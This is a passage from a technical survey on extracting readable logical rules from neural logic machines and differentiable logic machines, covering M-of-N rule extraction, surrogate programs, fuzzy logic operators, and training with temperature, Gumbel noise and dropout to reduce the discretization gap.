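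*Hard to Explain* (2024) finds that considering only realistic inputs, such as possible family trees, can make a network harder to explain. If a multi-layer perceptron is used to classify inputs as realistic or not, explaining even a single perceptron becomes as hard as explaining a multi-layer one. Written constraints, such as "no one is their own ancestor", avoid that particular difficulty.

### Extracting rules perceptron by perceptron

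Researchers were extracting rules from ordinary neural networks decades before the NLM. The direct method searches each perceptron for sets of inputs sufficient to exceed its threshold. Towell and Shavlik (1993) point out in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* that the number of sets to check doubles with every additional input. Even with a limit on the search, their version produced more than 300 rules for each of two DNA problems.

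Their alternative looks for rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions are true", which they call M-of-N rules. It has six steps:

1. Group the inputs of each perceptron that have similar weights.
2. Give every input in a group the group's average weight.
3. Remove groups that never affect the outcome.
4. Retrain only the thresholds, to repair the damage from the earlier steps.
5. Write each perceptron as a rule with the remaining weights and threshold.
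6. Where possible, replace the weights with plain counts.

In one of their examples, a perceptron has three inputs with weights of about 6.1 and four with weights of about 1.1. One heavy input and all four light ones add up to 10.5, while two heavy inputs add up to 12.2. If the threshold lies between these totals, the light inputs can never change the result, and the rule is "at least two of the three heavy inputs". A rule such as "at least 32 of 64 inputs" can also be written in a single line.

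Towell and Shavlik tested the method on recognizing promoters, short stretches of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene, and splice junctions, where the cell cuts out superfluous material. The extracted rules agreed with the network on 99% of the training examples for promoters and 93% for splice junctions. On new examples, the rules were about as accurate as the networks. For promoters, nine rules replaced about 3,000 weighted connections.

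The rules agreed with the networks much less often when the networks were wrong, only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for splice junctions. That is good for someone who wants accurate rules, but bad for someone who wants to use them to find the network's mistakes.

The method assumes that every inner value is close to 0 or 1 and that each perceptron keeps the meaning it had before training, and an NLM satisfies neither assumption. Towell and Shavlik could make the second because they built their networks from rules that biologists had already written, and training only corrected those rules. An NLM's perceptrons start with random weights, so they have no initial meaning to keep. Towell and Shavlik name this dependence on initial rules as a limitation of their method. Someone could still apply the six steps to an NLM and measure the agreement, but the 1993 results give little indication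 of how well the method would work.

### Fitting a program to the network's answers

Another approach ignores some or all of the weights and looks for a readable model, called a surrogate, that gives the same answers as the network. The trained network can label any number of new examples for fitting the surrogate. *NeuroRule* (2026) evolves sets of rules to imitate a network, and can do so without the original training data. Its rules were sometimes more accurate than the network, particularly on inputs unlike the training data. Rules that are more accurate than the network must differ from it on some inputs, so they describe the task better than they describe the network.

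A surrogate for an NLM would have to use relations and variables to carry over to larger scenes. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) shows the difference this makes in a game where an agent has to find a key and open a door. The method turned a trained network's behaviour on an 8 × 8 grid into a nine-rule Prolog program. The program also worked on 6 × 6 and 16 × 16 grids, with scores close to the network's. Decision trees that used fixed grid coordinates matched it at the training size but scored zero at every other size.

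Finding a relational program is difficult because it is the original ILP problem again, with the same exponential number of candidates. Dong and colleagues argue that a rule as complex as their nine-rule program for deciding whether a block should move is beyond most systems that build rules from templates. A trained NLM does provide the values of its invented predicates, which plain examples do not. A learner could look for a short program for each predicate in turn, which would divide one long search into many short ones. This would help only if the individual predicates had simple meanings.

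*NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses inner values in roughly this way for ordinary classifiers. The method takes one layer and finds, for each neuron, the threshold that best separates one class from the others. Each of the best neurons becomes a predicate that is true when the neuron exceeds its threshold. Each pattern of true and false predicates that occurs in the class becomes one alternative in a long OR, which a decision tree then shortens. Finally, the method translates the predicates into statements about the input.

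On four small benchmarks, the resulting rules agreed with the network in 90.3% to 92.7% of cases. They averaged 4 to 11 clauses, and extraction took 1 to 17 seconds. An earlier method, CGXplain, took between 9 seconds and almost 8 minutes, but its rules agreed with the network slightly more often on three of the four benchmarks.

One of these benchmarks has a known rule. Each example consists of ten numbers between 0 and 1, and the class depends on whether exactly one of the first two is above one half. A person can write this rule as two clauses of two conditions each. Geng and colleagues obtained about 11 clauses with an average of 7 conditions. This list was short and classified 89.6% of the examples correctly, but the method had not found the rule.

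Geng and colleagues also applied their method to DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, which was trained to sort tweets into four emotions. Rules over the neurons of the last layer were right on 80.58% of the tweets, compared with 80.59% for the model. The rules may still not be faithful to the model, since two classifiers with these scores could disagree on as many as 39% of the tweets. The rule set also contained 114 clauses about neurons, which a reader can't understand without a translation. When Geng and colleagues replaced the neurons with keywords and their positions, such as "sad" at the end of a tweet, the rules for sadness reached an F1 score of 0.499. F1 combines the share of sad tweets found with the share of detections that were correct, and a perfect score is 1. The translated rules therefore did better than a dictionary of emotional words, which scored 0.297,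 but were far from perfect.

### Formulas proved equal to a trained network

No one appears to have published rules extracted from a trained NLM between 2019 and late 2026. In the closest work, *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, Hara and Watanabe (2026) trained small networks of a different kind on the ten family and graph tasks of the NLM paper and on four helper tasks, such as recognizing sisters. They then extracted a formula from each network and tried to prove that the formula is equivalent to the network on every permitted input of any size, and that it is equivalent to the correct rule.

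The networks are designed to avoid several of the obstacles. They have at most 12 hidden sigmoid nodes. On-off switches select the connections, and training removes connections as long as this does not increase the errors on the training data. Between computation steps, the networks round every inner value to +1 or −1, so intermediate values cannot carry over to the next step.

The extraction divides all possible inputs into cases and, for each case, calculates an interval that must contain the network's output. For example, one network for "has a father" outputs about −8.4 for anyone without a father and about 15.4 for anyone with one. Since negative means false, the network computes exactly ∃y father(x, y).

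Counting needs an extra step because the number of objects is unlimited. In these networks a false value adds exactly 0 to a sum, so small errors cannot build up as they could in the NLM that added values over large families. A true value adds about 0.48, and the sum is capped at 8. Seventeen true values reach this cap, so the proof only has to cover counts from 0 to 16 and a single case for 17 or more.

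The proof succeeded in 74 of 100 training runs on the ten main tasks. In 13 runs the procedure found an input on which the network was wrong, and in the other 13 it could not decide. The proof succeeded in all ten runs for "has a father", but in only two of ten each for maternal great-uncles and for paths of at most six steps. Some extracted formulas differed in form from the handwritten ones. One network found paths of at most six steps by combining paths of at most two and at most four steps in the opposite order from the target formula, and the proof showed that the two versions are equivalent.

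The proof was also a much stricter check than testing. For the sister relation, six of the ten trained networks made no errors on the validation and test data, but only one of them passed the proof.

Knowing the correct formula helped Hara and Watanabe considerably. They used it to decide when to stop training and which network to keep, and they also specified which earlier networks each new one could reuse. Someone with an unexplained network would not have the correct formula. However, proving that the extracted formula equals the network does not require it, so that step could in principle work for an unknown rule.

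Extraction from an NLM is therefore possible in principle. Every NLM with true-or-false inputs has an exact formula, and the first layer of the family-tree networks would fit in short tables. Extraction may be impractical for the deeper layers, where perceptrons with up to 96 inputs pass unrounded values to one another, but nobody appears to have measured how complicated the trained layers are. Zimmer and colleagues claim that an NLM cannot provide an interpretable solution. This is accurate in the narrower sense that training an NLM does not produce a readable program and that no published procedure turns the trained network into one.

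## Replacing perceptrons with soft logic operators

A differentiable logic machine (DLM) prepares the inputs to each layer as an NLM does, by expansion, reduction and permutation. The two differ only in the last step of each layer, where an NLM feeds all the available predicates into a perceptron and a DLM uses a unit that can compute only an AND or an OR of a small, fixed number of them. Zimmer and colleagues designed this unit so that, when its weights are exactly 0 or 1, it is a rule that a person can write in one line.

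### The DLM unit

In the simplest version, each unit has two slots. Each slot computes a weighted average of the input predicates P₁ to Pₖ:

Q = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₖPₖ

Q′ = w′₁P₁ + w′₂P₂ + … + w′ₖPₖ

The weights in each slot come from a softmax, so they are positive and add up to 1. An AND unit outputs Q·Q′, and an OR unit outputs Q + Q′ − Q·Q′. If one weight in each slot is 1 and the others are 0, Q and Q′ are single predicates. For inputs of 0 or 1, the AND unit then outputs 1 exactly when both predicates are true, and the OR unit outputs 1 exactly when at least one is true. Like an NLM, a DLM can run on scenes of any size.

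A perceptron can express "not" with a negative weight, but softmax weights are never negative. The DLM therefore computes 1 − x for every input x and adds these negated predicates to the options.

It also includes two constants, because a unit must fill both slots even when a rule has only one condition. AND units can select True, which has the value 1, and OR units can select False, which has the value 0. Since P·1 = P and P + 0 − P·0 = P, a predicate P paired with either constant passes to the next layer unchanged.

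In Zimmer and colleagues' implementation, half of the units in each group compute AND and half compute OR. Half of each kind select both conditions from the plain predicates, and the rest select one plain and one negated predicate. No single unit can compute "neither a nor b", but one layer can compute "a or b" and the next can negate it.

Two layers are enough to find the moveable blocks from On and IsGround. Layer 1 computes

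- Under(x, y) ← True ∧ On(y, x)
- NotGround(x) ← True ∧ ¬IsGround(x)

and layer 2 computes

- Moveable(x) ← NotGround(x) ∧ ¬∃y Under(x, y).

The NLM with hand-chosen weights also used two layers for this, but its outputs were only close to 0 or 1. A DLM with weights of 0 and 1 outputs exactly 0 or 1, so it passes no error on to later layers.

### One rule with two sets of weights

Zimmer and colleagues illustrate the unit with a rule for blocks that have something on top of them:

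BlockNotTop(x) ← ¬Top(x) ∧ ∃y On(x, y)

Top(x) means "nothing rests on x". In this example it is an input, true of u and w and false of v and the floor. The second condition excludes the floor, which rests on nothing. Reducing On gives two more predicates, "x rests on something" and "x rests on everything". One slot of the unit selects from True and the negations of these three predicates, and the other selects from True and the three predicates themselves.

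Suppose first that each slot puts a weight of 1 on the right option. The unit then computes the rule exactly, outputting 1 for v and 0 for everything else.

Now suppose each slot puts only 0.7 on the right option. The first slot puts its remaining 0.3 on "x rests on nothing", and the second puts its remaining 0.3 on Top.

| Object | ¬Top | ∃y On | Output with weights 0 and 1 | Q | Q′ | Output with weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
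|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| v | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| w | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| floor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output for v is below 0.5 and rounds to "false", although both correct predicates have more than twice the weight of their rivals. Multiplying out Q·Q′ shows why. The unit computes a weighted average of four rules:

| Weight | Rule | True of |
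|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | ¬Top(x) ∧ ∃y On(x, y) | v |
| 0.21 | ¬Top(x) ∧ Top(x) | nothing |
| 0.21 | ¬∃y On(x, y) ∧ ∃y On(x, y) | nothing |
| 0.09 | ¬∃y On(x, y) ∧ Top(x) | nothing in this scene |

The same calculation works for any unit, including OR units, because the weights in each slot add up to 1. The unit's output is a weighted average of the rules it could become, and the weight of each rule is the product of its two slot weights. The unit is a single rule when one of these products is 1 and a blend otherwise. With 0.99 on one option in each slot, the main rule has a weight of about 0.98, so the blend is close to that rule.

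The result also depends on where the leftover weight goes. If each slot's 0.3 goes to True instead, the output is 1 for v and 0.3 for u, w and the floor, and all four round correctly. A later layer can still go wrong, because the OR of two 0.3s is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.51, which rounds to "true".

Hardening replaces each soft choice with its most heavily weighted option and each soft operator with its Boolean version. This turns both of these blends into the correct rule. Hardening can also harm a trained network, because later layers may have adapted to values such as 0.49 or 0.3. Zimmer and colleagues therefore lower the softmax temperature and add noise during training to push each slot towards a single predicate.

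### Product, minimum or Łukasiewicz

Multiplication is one of many functions that agree with AND when the inputs are 0 or 1. Fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, uses a family of such functions called t-norms. A t-norm gives the same output regardless of the order or grouping of its inputs, never decreases when an input increases, and returns a when it combines any value a with 1. Each t-norm T has a matching OR, 1 − T(1 − a, 1 − b), because "a or b" means "not both false".

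The table compares three common families of soft logic operators at a = 0.6 and b = 0.7. The gradient column shows how fast the output rises with a and with b, which determines how much training can change each value.

| Family | Operator | Formula | Value at (0.6, 0.7) | Gradient for a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | AND | a·b | 0.42 | 0.7 and 0.6 |
| Product | OR | a + b − a·b | 0.88 | 0.3 and 0.4 |
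| Minimum/maximum | AND | min(a, b) | 0.6 | 1 and 0 |
| Minimum/maximum | OR | max(a, b) | 0.7 | 0 and 1 |
| Łukasiewicz | AND | max(a + b − 1, 0) | 0.3 | 1 and 1 |
| Łukasiewicz | OR | min(a + b, 1) | 1 | 0 and 0 |

The choice of soft AND can change the answer as well as the gradient. At these inputs, the minimum rounds to "true", while the other two ANDs round to "false".

Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, studied how these gradients affect learning. The minimum and maximum pass a strong gradient to only one input at a time, which can trap gradient descent. Take the formula "(a or b) and (not a or c)", starting from a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1. The first bracket has the lower value, 0.4, and a is its larger term, so training raises a. Once a passes 0.5, the second bracket has the lower value and "not a" is its larger term, so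 training lowers a again. It never changes b or c, although raising either would lead to a solution. Van Krieken and colleagues found that training reached a solution from 88.8% of random starting points. With the product, b and c would have gradients of about 0.38 and 0.21 at the same starting point, so both would begin to rise immediately.

The Łukasiewicz operators have large regions where the gradient is zero, so no learning can happen there. For an AND of two inputs, this region covers half of all possible input values. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that for n inputs, the gradient is nonzero for only 1/n! of the possible values, which is about one in 3.6 million for ten inputs. On the formula "(a and b) or (c and not a)", Łukasiewicz operators reached a solution from about 83.5% of random starts, while the minimum and maximum operators reached one from every start.

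The product gives both inputs a nonzero gradient almost everywhere, but that gradient can be small. The gradient for a is b, so if both inputs are 0.1, both change slowly even though the AND is far from true. Gradients also shrink as they pass back through the layers. If each of eight layers passes on half of the gradient, only 0.4% reaches the first. Van Krieken and colleagues find the product version of OR more sensible, because its gradient for a is 1 − b, which is large when b is false and a must be true for the OR to be true.

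The product also treats its inputs as independent probabilities. If P is 0.6, "P and P" evaluates to 0.36 instead of 0.6, and "P and not P" to 0.24 instead of 0. Zimmer and colleagues accept this because they want a program that runs on values of exactly 0 and 1, where these errors don't occur.

For "there exists" and "for all", the DLM keeps the maximum and minimum. The product would be a poor choice, at least for networks that must handle larger scenes. If a predicate has the value 0.99 for each of 100 objects, the minimum is 0.99, but the product is 0.37, which rounds to "false". The DLM therefore mixes operators from two families. Van Krieken and colleagues also got their best results with mixtures, even though these no longer satisfy all the usual laws of logic, and *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) reaches the same conclusion.

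However, these results come from a different task. Van Krieken and colleagues use a known formula to correct a network's predictions about unlabelled data, while a DLM has to find the formula. Evans and Grefenstette provide closer evidence with ∂ILP. They tried all three versions of AND on 20 rule-learning tasks, and the product consistently did best. They also replaced the maximum with the product version of OR when adding new conclusions to old ones, because the maximum had interfered with the gradients.

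Nguy and Wasilewski (2025), in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks Based on Fuzzy Łukasiewicz T-norm*, compared the three families in another kind of logic network. In a logic gate network, each unit's two inputs are chosen at random and then fixed, and the unit learns a softmax over the 16 possible Boolean functions of two inputs. A DLM unit instead has a fixed operator and learns which inputs to use. The table shows accuracy after hardening. In the last column, each unit started with a 90% weight on the function that passes on its first input.

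| Task | Product | Minimum/maximum | Łukasiewicz | Łukasiewicz, pass-through start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONK-2 (an artificial logical rule) | 78.2% | 89.3% | 56.9% | 61.6% |
| Adult (income from census data) | 84.8% | 75.4% | 82.6% | 84.6% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits, larger network) | 97.6% | 93.3% | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, largest network) | 60.3% | 57.3% | 53.5% | 57.8% |

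The product did best on three of these four tasks. The pass-through start nearly closed the gap on two of them, which supports the idea that zero gradients were limiting the Łukasiewicz networks. But with this start, accuracy on MONK-3, a small task with some mislabelled examples, fell from 94.0% to 78.2%. Nguy and Wasilewski measured accuracy after hardening, so a low score can mean that the soft network trained badly or that it lost accuracy in the conversion.

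None of these tasks involves relations among objects. Zimmer and colleagues ran an ablation study, removing or changing the noise and other training aids one at a time, but they did not vary the operator. The product is therefore a well-supported choice for the DLM, though most of the evidence comes from other systems.

### Where the learnable weight sits

The DLM is one of several systems that learn readable rules by gradient descent. These systems differ in what each weight refers to, which determines what a reader can extract and which rules the system can learn.

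∂ILP generates complete rules from templates. Each rule has exactly two conditions, and two rules joined by OR define each predicate. ∂ILP gives a weight to every possible pair of rules, and a softmax turns these weights into probabilities. The system then applies all the pairs to the known facts and averages their conclusions. A heavily weighted pair is easy to read because it is a full definition of a predicate.

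∂ILP also applies the same rules repeatedly, so a rule can refer to itself. One task was to find the nodes of a graph that lie on a cycle. Evans and Grefenstette report this solution:

- Cyclic(x) ← Path(x, x)
- Path(x, y) ← Edge(x, y)
- Path(x, y) ← Path(x, z) ∧ Path(z, y)

∂ILP invented the predicate written here as Path, and it solved the task from every random start. A DLM cannot learn this program because each layer defines new predicates from those of the layer before. It can find cycles only up to a length that depends on its depth. Zimmer and colleagues say that a large enough DLM can express any program in a broad class that includes negation, but they rely on a proof from the NLM paper that excludes rules that refer to themselves.

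Weighting whole rules takes a lot of memory. If each of two templates produces 100 candidate rules, ∂ILP needs 10,000 weights for one predicate, one for each pair of rules. Weighting the two rules separately would take only 200, but Evans and Grefenstette found this much less effective. They also excluded predicates of arity 3 or more to save memory.

This limit probably explains why ∂ILP ran out of memory on 2-OutDegree, the task of finding nodes with exactly two outgoing edges. With only two conditions per rule, ∂ILP would have to build the task's four-node rule in stages, using an invented predicate that relates a node to two of its neighbours and another rule that checks for a third. The invented predicate takes three arguments, so ten nodes give it 1,000 combinations of arguments, compared with 100 for a two-argument predicate. The extra argument also increases the number of candidate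 rules.

∂ILP's rules also lack "not", which would be another obstacle. Without "not", adding an edge can never make a conclusion false, so the rules cannot express "exactly two" from the edges alone. The same is true of "exactly one", yet ∂ILP scored 100% on that task in the NLM paper. That experiment must have provided negation in some form, perhaps as an extra input.

Payani and Fekri (2019), in *Learning Algorithms via Neural Logic Networks*, build differentiable neural logic ILP (dNL-ILP) from soft ANDs and ORs, without a list of candidate rules. A weight determines whether a predicate belongs to a given AND or OR. In an AND, a predicate with truth value x and membership weight m contributes the factor 1 − m(1 − x), which is x when m is 1 and 1 when m is 0, so a predicate with zero weight has no effect. A layer of ANDs followed by a layer of ORs can then represent any formula of the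 form "(a and b and c) or (d and e) or …", with any number of conditions in each bracket. *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (2021) describes dNL-ILP's main advantage as learning rules directly instead of searching through restrictive templates.

This freedom may make training harder. Suppose an AND includes the right predicates, all true, but also gives membership weights of 0.05 to 60 irrelevant predicates that are false. Each irrelevant predicate contributes a factor of 0.95, and 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.05, so the unit outputs "false" when it should output "true". In a DLM slot, the predicates' weights have a fixed total, so if the right predicate is true and has a weight of 0.95, the slot's value is at least 0.95, however many other predicates there are.

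Zimmer and colleagues, who designed DLM, ran dNL-ILP on the ten family and graph tasks. Its best runs reached 100% on four of them, while DLM's best runs did so on all ten. On 2-OutDegree, dNL-ILP scored 83.4% on graphs of 10 nodes and 8.2% on graphs of 50. Zimmer and colleagues attribute the results to the very general form of its programs. They also had to choose its settings themselves, because its designers, Payani and Fekri, had not tested it on these tasks. Payani and Fekri report that in their own experiments it outperformed the best earlier neural ILP solver on decimal arithmetic and sorting. They also report that it can invent predicates and learn rules that refer to themselves.

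*Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Rule Induction* (Glanois and colleagues, 2022) keeps templates but learns how to fill them. In a template such as P(x, y) ← Q(x, z) ∧ R(z, y), the blanks Q and R each have a learned list of numbers, called a vector, and so does every available predicate. The closer a predicate's vector is to a blank's vector, the more weight the predicate gets there. After training, the best-matching predicate fills each blank, which gives a readable rule. The templates are general enough for many tasks, but they contain no negation, and the system cannot learn a rule whose shape they do not allow. *Logical Rule Induction and Theory Learning Using Neural Theorem Proving* (Campero, Pareja and colleagues, 2018) had earlier used vectors in a similar way to learn rules by forward chaining.

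| System | Each weight refers to | Readable result | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∂ILP | a pair of complete rules | full definitions of predicates | two conditions per rule, arity of at most 2, no "not" |
| dNL-ILP | a predicate's membership in an AND or OR | one formula with brackets of any length | few limits on form, which may make training harder |
| Hierarchical rule induction | a predicate's match with a blank in a template | a filled-in template | only the shapes of the templates, no "not" |
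| DLM | a predicate in one slot of an AND or OR | a chain of short rules | a fixed number of conditions per unit, no rules that refer to themselves |

DLM slots resemble template blanks, but a template also fixes how the variables are connected. In the example above, z always links the two conditions. A DLM can build this connection and many others by expanding, permuting and reducing predicates, so the user does not need to guess the rule's shape in advance.

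The DLM's separate weights for each slot need far less memory than ∂ILP's weights for every combination, but during training they can also put weight on unwanted combinations. Suppose that "a and b" and "c and d" both look promising. ∂ILP can give each candidate half of the weight. A DLM unit that divides its first slot between a and c, and its second between b and d, also gives a quarter of the weight each to "a and d" and "c and b", which may be useless. Evans and Grefenstette saw a similar problem when they tried separate weights for the two rules of a pair. The DLM depends more heavily than ∂ILP on its training method to settle on one combination.

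### What two slots give up

A perceptron can weigh all of its inputs at once. For example, σ(a + b + c − 1.5) computes "at least two of a, b and c are true" in a single step. A DLM with two slots per unit needs three layers:

1. Compute Both ← a ∧ b and Either ← a ∨ b, and copy c.
2. Compute Extra ← c ∧ Either, and copy Both.
3. Compute AtLeastTwo ← Both ∨ Extra.

This takes six units, two of which only copy a predicate to the next layer.

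The difference grows with the number of conditions. A 64-input perceptron in an inner NLM layer can compute "at least 32 are true" in one step, while eight DLM units with two slots each can read at most 16 of the 64 inputs. More layers do not necessarily help, because later layers cannot use what these units leave out unless units of another arity pass it on. A DLM is therefore badly suited to tasks in which the answer depends on weighing many weak pieces of evidence. The family and graph tasks are different because people can write each rule as a series of steps with few conditions.

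This design keeps every unit short enough to read. With 64 inputs and the constant True, a two-slot AND without negation has 65 × 65 = 4,225 possible settings, each of which is one line with at most two conditions. Zimmer and colleagues allow units with more than two slots, which can make a program shorter, but each additional slot makes the rules longer and adds another soft choice to be learned in training.

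## Training so that each soft choice settles on one predicate

A DLM's training error can fall almost to zero while its slots still blend several predicates, and hardening may then change its answers. To prevent this, Zimmer and colleagues add noise to the scores, lower the temperature during training, and use dropout.

### Why a perfect fit can still be a blend

For each tuple of objects, the training error is −ln(p), where p is the value the network gives to the correct answer. The error is 0.69 when p is 0.5, 0.01 when p is 0.99, and 0 when p is 1. The formula contains the network's outputs but not its slot weights, so two networks with the same outputs have the same error even if their weights differ.

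Suppose a slot puts weight w on "has a father" and 1 − w on "has a mother". If everyone in the training families has either both parents or neither, the two predicates have the same value for each person, and the slot outputs that value whatever w is. The error then doesn't depend on w, so its gradient with respect to w is zero and training leaves w unchanged.

One of the programs that Zimmer and colleagues extracted shows that these two predicates really are interchangeable in their data. The program has nine rules for "has a father", which reduce to

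HasFather(x) ← (∃y Father(x, y) ∨ ∃y Mother(x, y)) ∧ ∃y Mother(x, y).

The right-hand side is true exactly when x has a mother. All ten runs on this task scored 100%, which this program can do only if nobody in the test families has just one recorded parent.

Hardening is harmless in such a case, at least on similar families, because either choice gives the same answers, but it does harm when the blend computes something that its heaviest option does not. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that also applies to a DLM slot if an earlier layer has computed "a or b". The slot puts a weight of 0.4 on a, 0.3 on b and 0.3 on "a or b".

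| a | b | Blend | "a or b" | After hardening (a alone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The blend rounds to "a or b" in every row, but hardening turns it into a, which is wrong in the second row.

Values such as 0.6 still have a noticeable error, so training would normally go on adjusting the weights, but later layers can remove most of that error. If a unit computes the OR of a predicate with itself, the Boolean result is the same predicate, but the soft result moves towards 1. For example, 0.6 becomes 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.84, and two more such layers raise it to 0.97 and then 0.999, while 0 stays at 0. The network then fits the data almost perfectly with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and fails once hardened. The programs of Zimmer and colleagues contain many units that combine a predicate with itself. They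 attribute this redundancy to using a larger network than the task needs, but some of these units may also have sharpened soft values during training.

### Temperature, noise and dropout

The DLM divides every score by a temperature τ before it applies the softmax:

w_P = e^(θ_P/τ) / Σ e^(θ_P′/τ)

Here θ_P is the learned score of predicate P, and the sum runs over all the predicates that the slot can choose. Lowering τ magnifies the differences between scores. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are:

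| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | almost 0 |

Starting at a very low temperature would fix each choice too early. The gradient for a predicate's score is proportional to the predicate's weight divided by τ. For the predicate with score 1, this ratio is about 500 times smaller at a temperature of 0.1 than at 1, so a good predicate that started in second place could hardly catch up.

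In supervised training, Zimmer and colleagues lower the temperature only from 1 to about 0.5, so differences between the scores have to account for most of the concentration of weight on one predicate. To hold 99% of the weight when 64 other predicates share the same score, a predicate must score about 8.8 higher than they do at a temperature of 1, and 4.4 higher at 0.5. Lowering the temperature also cannot break a tie, because equal scores give equal weights at every temperature.

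The second device adds a random number G_P to each score:

w_P = e^((θ_P + G_P)/τ) / Σ e^((θ_P′ + G_P′)/τ)

This formula is the Gumbel-softmax. Its random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution with scale β, so G = −β·ln(−ln u), where u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The probability that a predicate has the highest noisy score equals its softmax weight at temperature β. For example, with β = 1 and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the three predicates come first in 67%, 24% and 9% of draws.

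Early in training, the noise occasionally lets weaker candidates lead, so they continue to receive useful gradients. It also penalizes blends. A network that relies on weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 rarely gets them, because the noise keeps changing the proportions, whereas a predicate with a large lead keeps nearly all the weight under most draws. Zimmer and colleagues compare training with noise to descending a smoother error surface, with less risk of stopping early at a poor solution. Noise does not help the network choose between interchangeable predicates, since changing their proportions leaves the output unchanged.

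Dropout, the third device, switches off randomly chosen parts of a network during each training step. Zimmer and colleagues use it to make the weights more independent of one another. All three devices weaken as training proceeds:

| Setting | Start | Decay factor | Approximate final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature τ | 1 | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| Noise scale β | 1 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| Dropout probability | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.0005 |

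This schedule's final values are best treated as rough. The noise scale takes about 262 decay steps to fall from 1 to 0.005, and in that time the temperature would fall to 0.27.

### What each device contributes

In their ablation study, Zimmer and colleagues trained each variant of the method five times on each of the ten family and graph tasks, and hardened each network before testing it. A successful seed is a run that reaches 100% accuracy.

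| Training method | Successful seeds | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 58% | 97.3% |
| Noise that does not decrease | 68% | 97.7% |
| No dropout | 70% | 99.3% |
| Gaussian instead of Gumbel noise | 80% | 99.7% |
| Full method | 95% | 99.8% |

The full method did clearly better than training without noise. Some of the smaller differences mean little because, with 50 runs per row, 68% and 70% differ by a single run. The 95% figure cannot come from 50 runs, since that would require 47.5 successes. It probably comes from a separate comparison with other systems, where the average over the ten runs per task is also 95%. An earlier version of the paper also labels the second row as keeping the dropout probability constant. If that is correct, the row changes two things at once.

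None of these variants keeps the temperature constant, so the experiment does not measure what lowering it adds. The experiment is good evidence for decreasing noise and some evidence for dropout.

Average accuracy makes the weaker methods look much better than they are. Without noise, 42% of runs produced a wrong program, yet average accuracy was 97.3%. If the other 58% scored 100%, the failed runs averaged about 94%. A family of 100 people has 9,900 ordered pairs, so a program with 99.8% accuracy on a relation between two people gets about 20 of them wrong. These errors may all come from one missing condition, or they may include most of the few pairs for which the relation is true.

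### Successful seeds compared with other systems

The separate comparison used ten runs per task for the DLM, the NLM and dNL-ILP:

| Task | DLM | NLM | dNL-ILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a father | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Has a sister | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Grandparent | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Uncle | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Maternal great-uncle | 70% | 20% | 0% |
| Next to a red node | 90% | 90% | 100% |
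| Path of at most four steps | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Path of at most six steps | 90% | 60% | 0% |
| Exactly one outgoing edge | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Exactly two outgoing edges | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Average | 95% | 86% | 32% |

The readable model, the DLM, trained more reliably than the NLM here, even though its restricted units might have made training harder. The advantage comes from only three tasks, and mostly from maternal great-uncles, where the DLM succeeded in seven runs and the NLM in two. If both had the same true success rate on that task, a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time. The results are strong evidence that readability did not make training less reliable on these tasks, but weaker evidence that it made training more reliable.

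dNL-ILP scored low partly because of its settings. Zimmer and colleagues limited it to one invented predicate and three variables because it performed worse with more, and several of these tasks are hard to express within those limits. It was the only system to succeed in every run on the simple task of finding nodes next to a red one.

A user can train several times and keep the best program, so the success rate determines how many runs they need. At a success rate of 70%, two runs give a 91% chance of at least one correct program. At 20%, it takes eleven runs to reach the same chance.

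The three DLM runs that failed on maternal great-uncles came very close to 100% accuracy. On families of 100 people, accuracy over the ten runs had a standard deviation of 0.08 percentage points. If the three runs fell short by equal amounts, each was about 0.17 points below 100%, or about 17 wrong pairs per family.

### Measuring the discretization gap

These experiments give the DLM's accuracy only after hardening, so a failed run may have trained badly, or trained well and then lost accuracy when hardened. Telling these cases apart requires testing the network before and after hardening. The difference in accuracy is called the discretization gap, and researchers have studied it most closely in logic gate networks, whose units learn which of 16 Boolean functions to apply.

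*Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues, 2022) introduced these networks to make image classification fast. A hardened network is a plain circuit that can classify about a million small images per second on one processor core. It may have millions of gates, so a person cannot read it as a program. The training method is still relevant to the DLM because both systems learn a weighted blend of options and then keep only the one with the largest weight.

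Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (*Mind the Gap*, 2025) trained networks with 12 layers of 256,000 gates on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. With ordinary soft training, hardening reduced accuracy by about 3%, and 49.81% of the gates were "unused", meaning their weights were still about as evenly spread as at the start. The drop in accuracy also grew with depth.

Their remedy adds Gumbel noise to the gate scores and uses only the gate with the highest noisy score, so the network computes with single gates during training, as it will after hardening. Choosing a single gate has no useful gradient, so the method uses the gradient of the soft blend instead (a straight-through estimator). The gap fell by 98%, no unused gates remained, and training reached the same accuracy 4.5 times faster.

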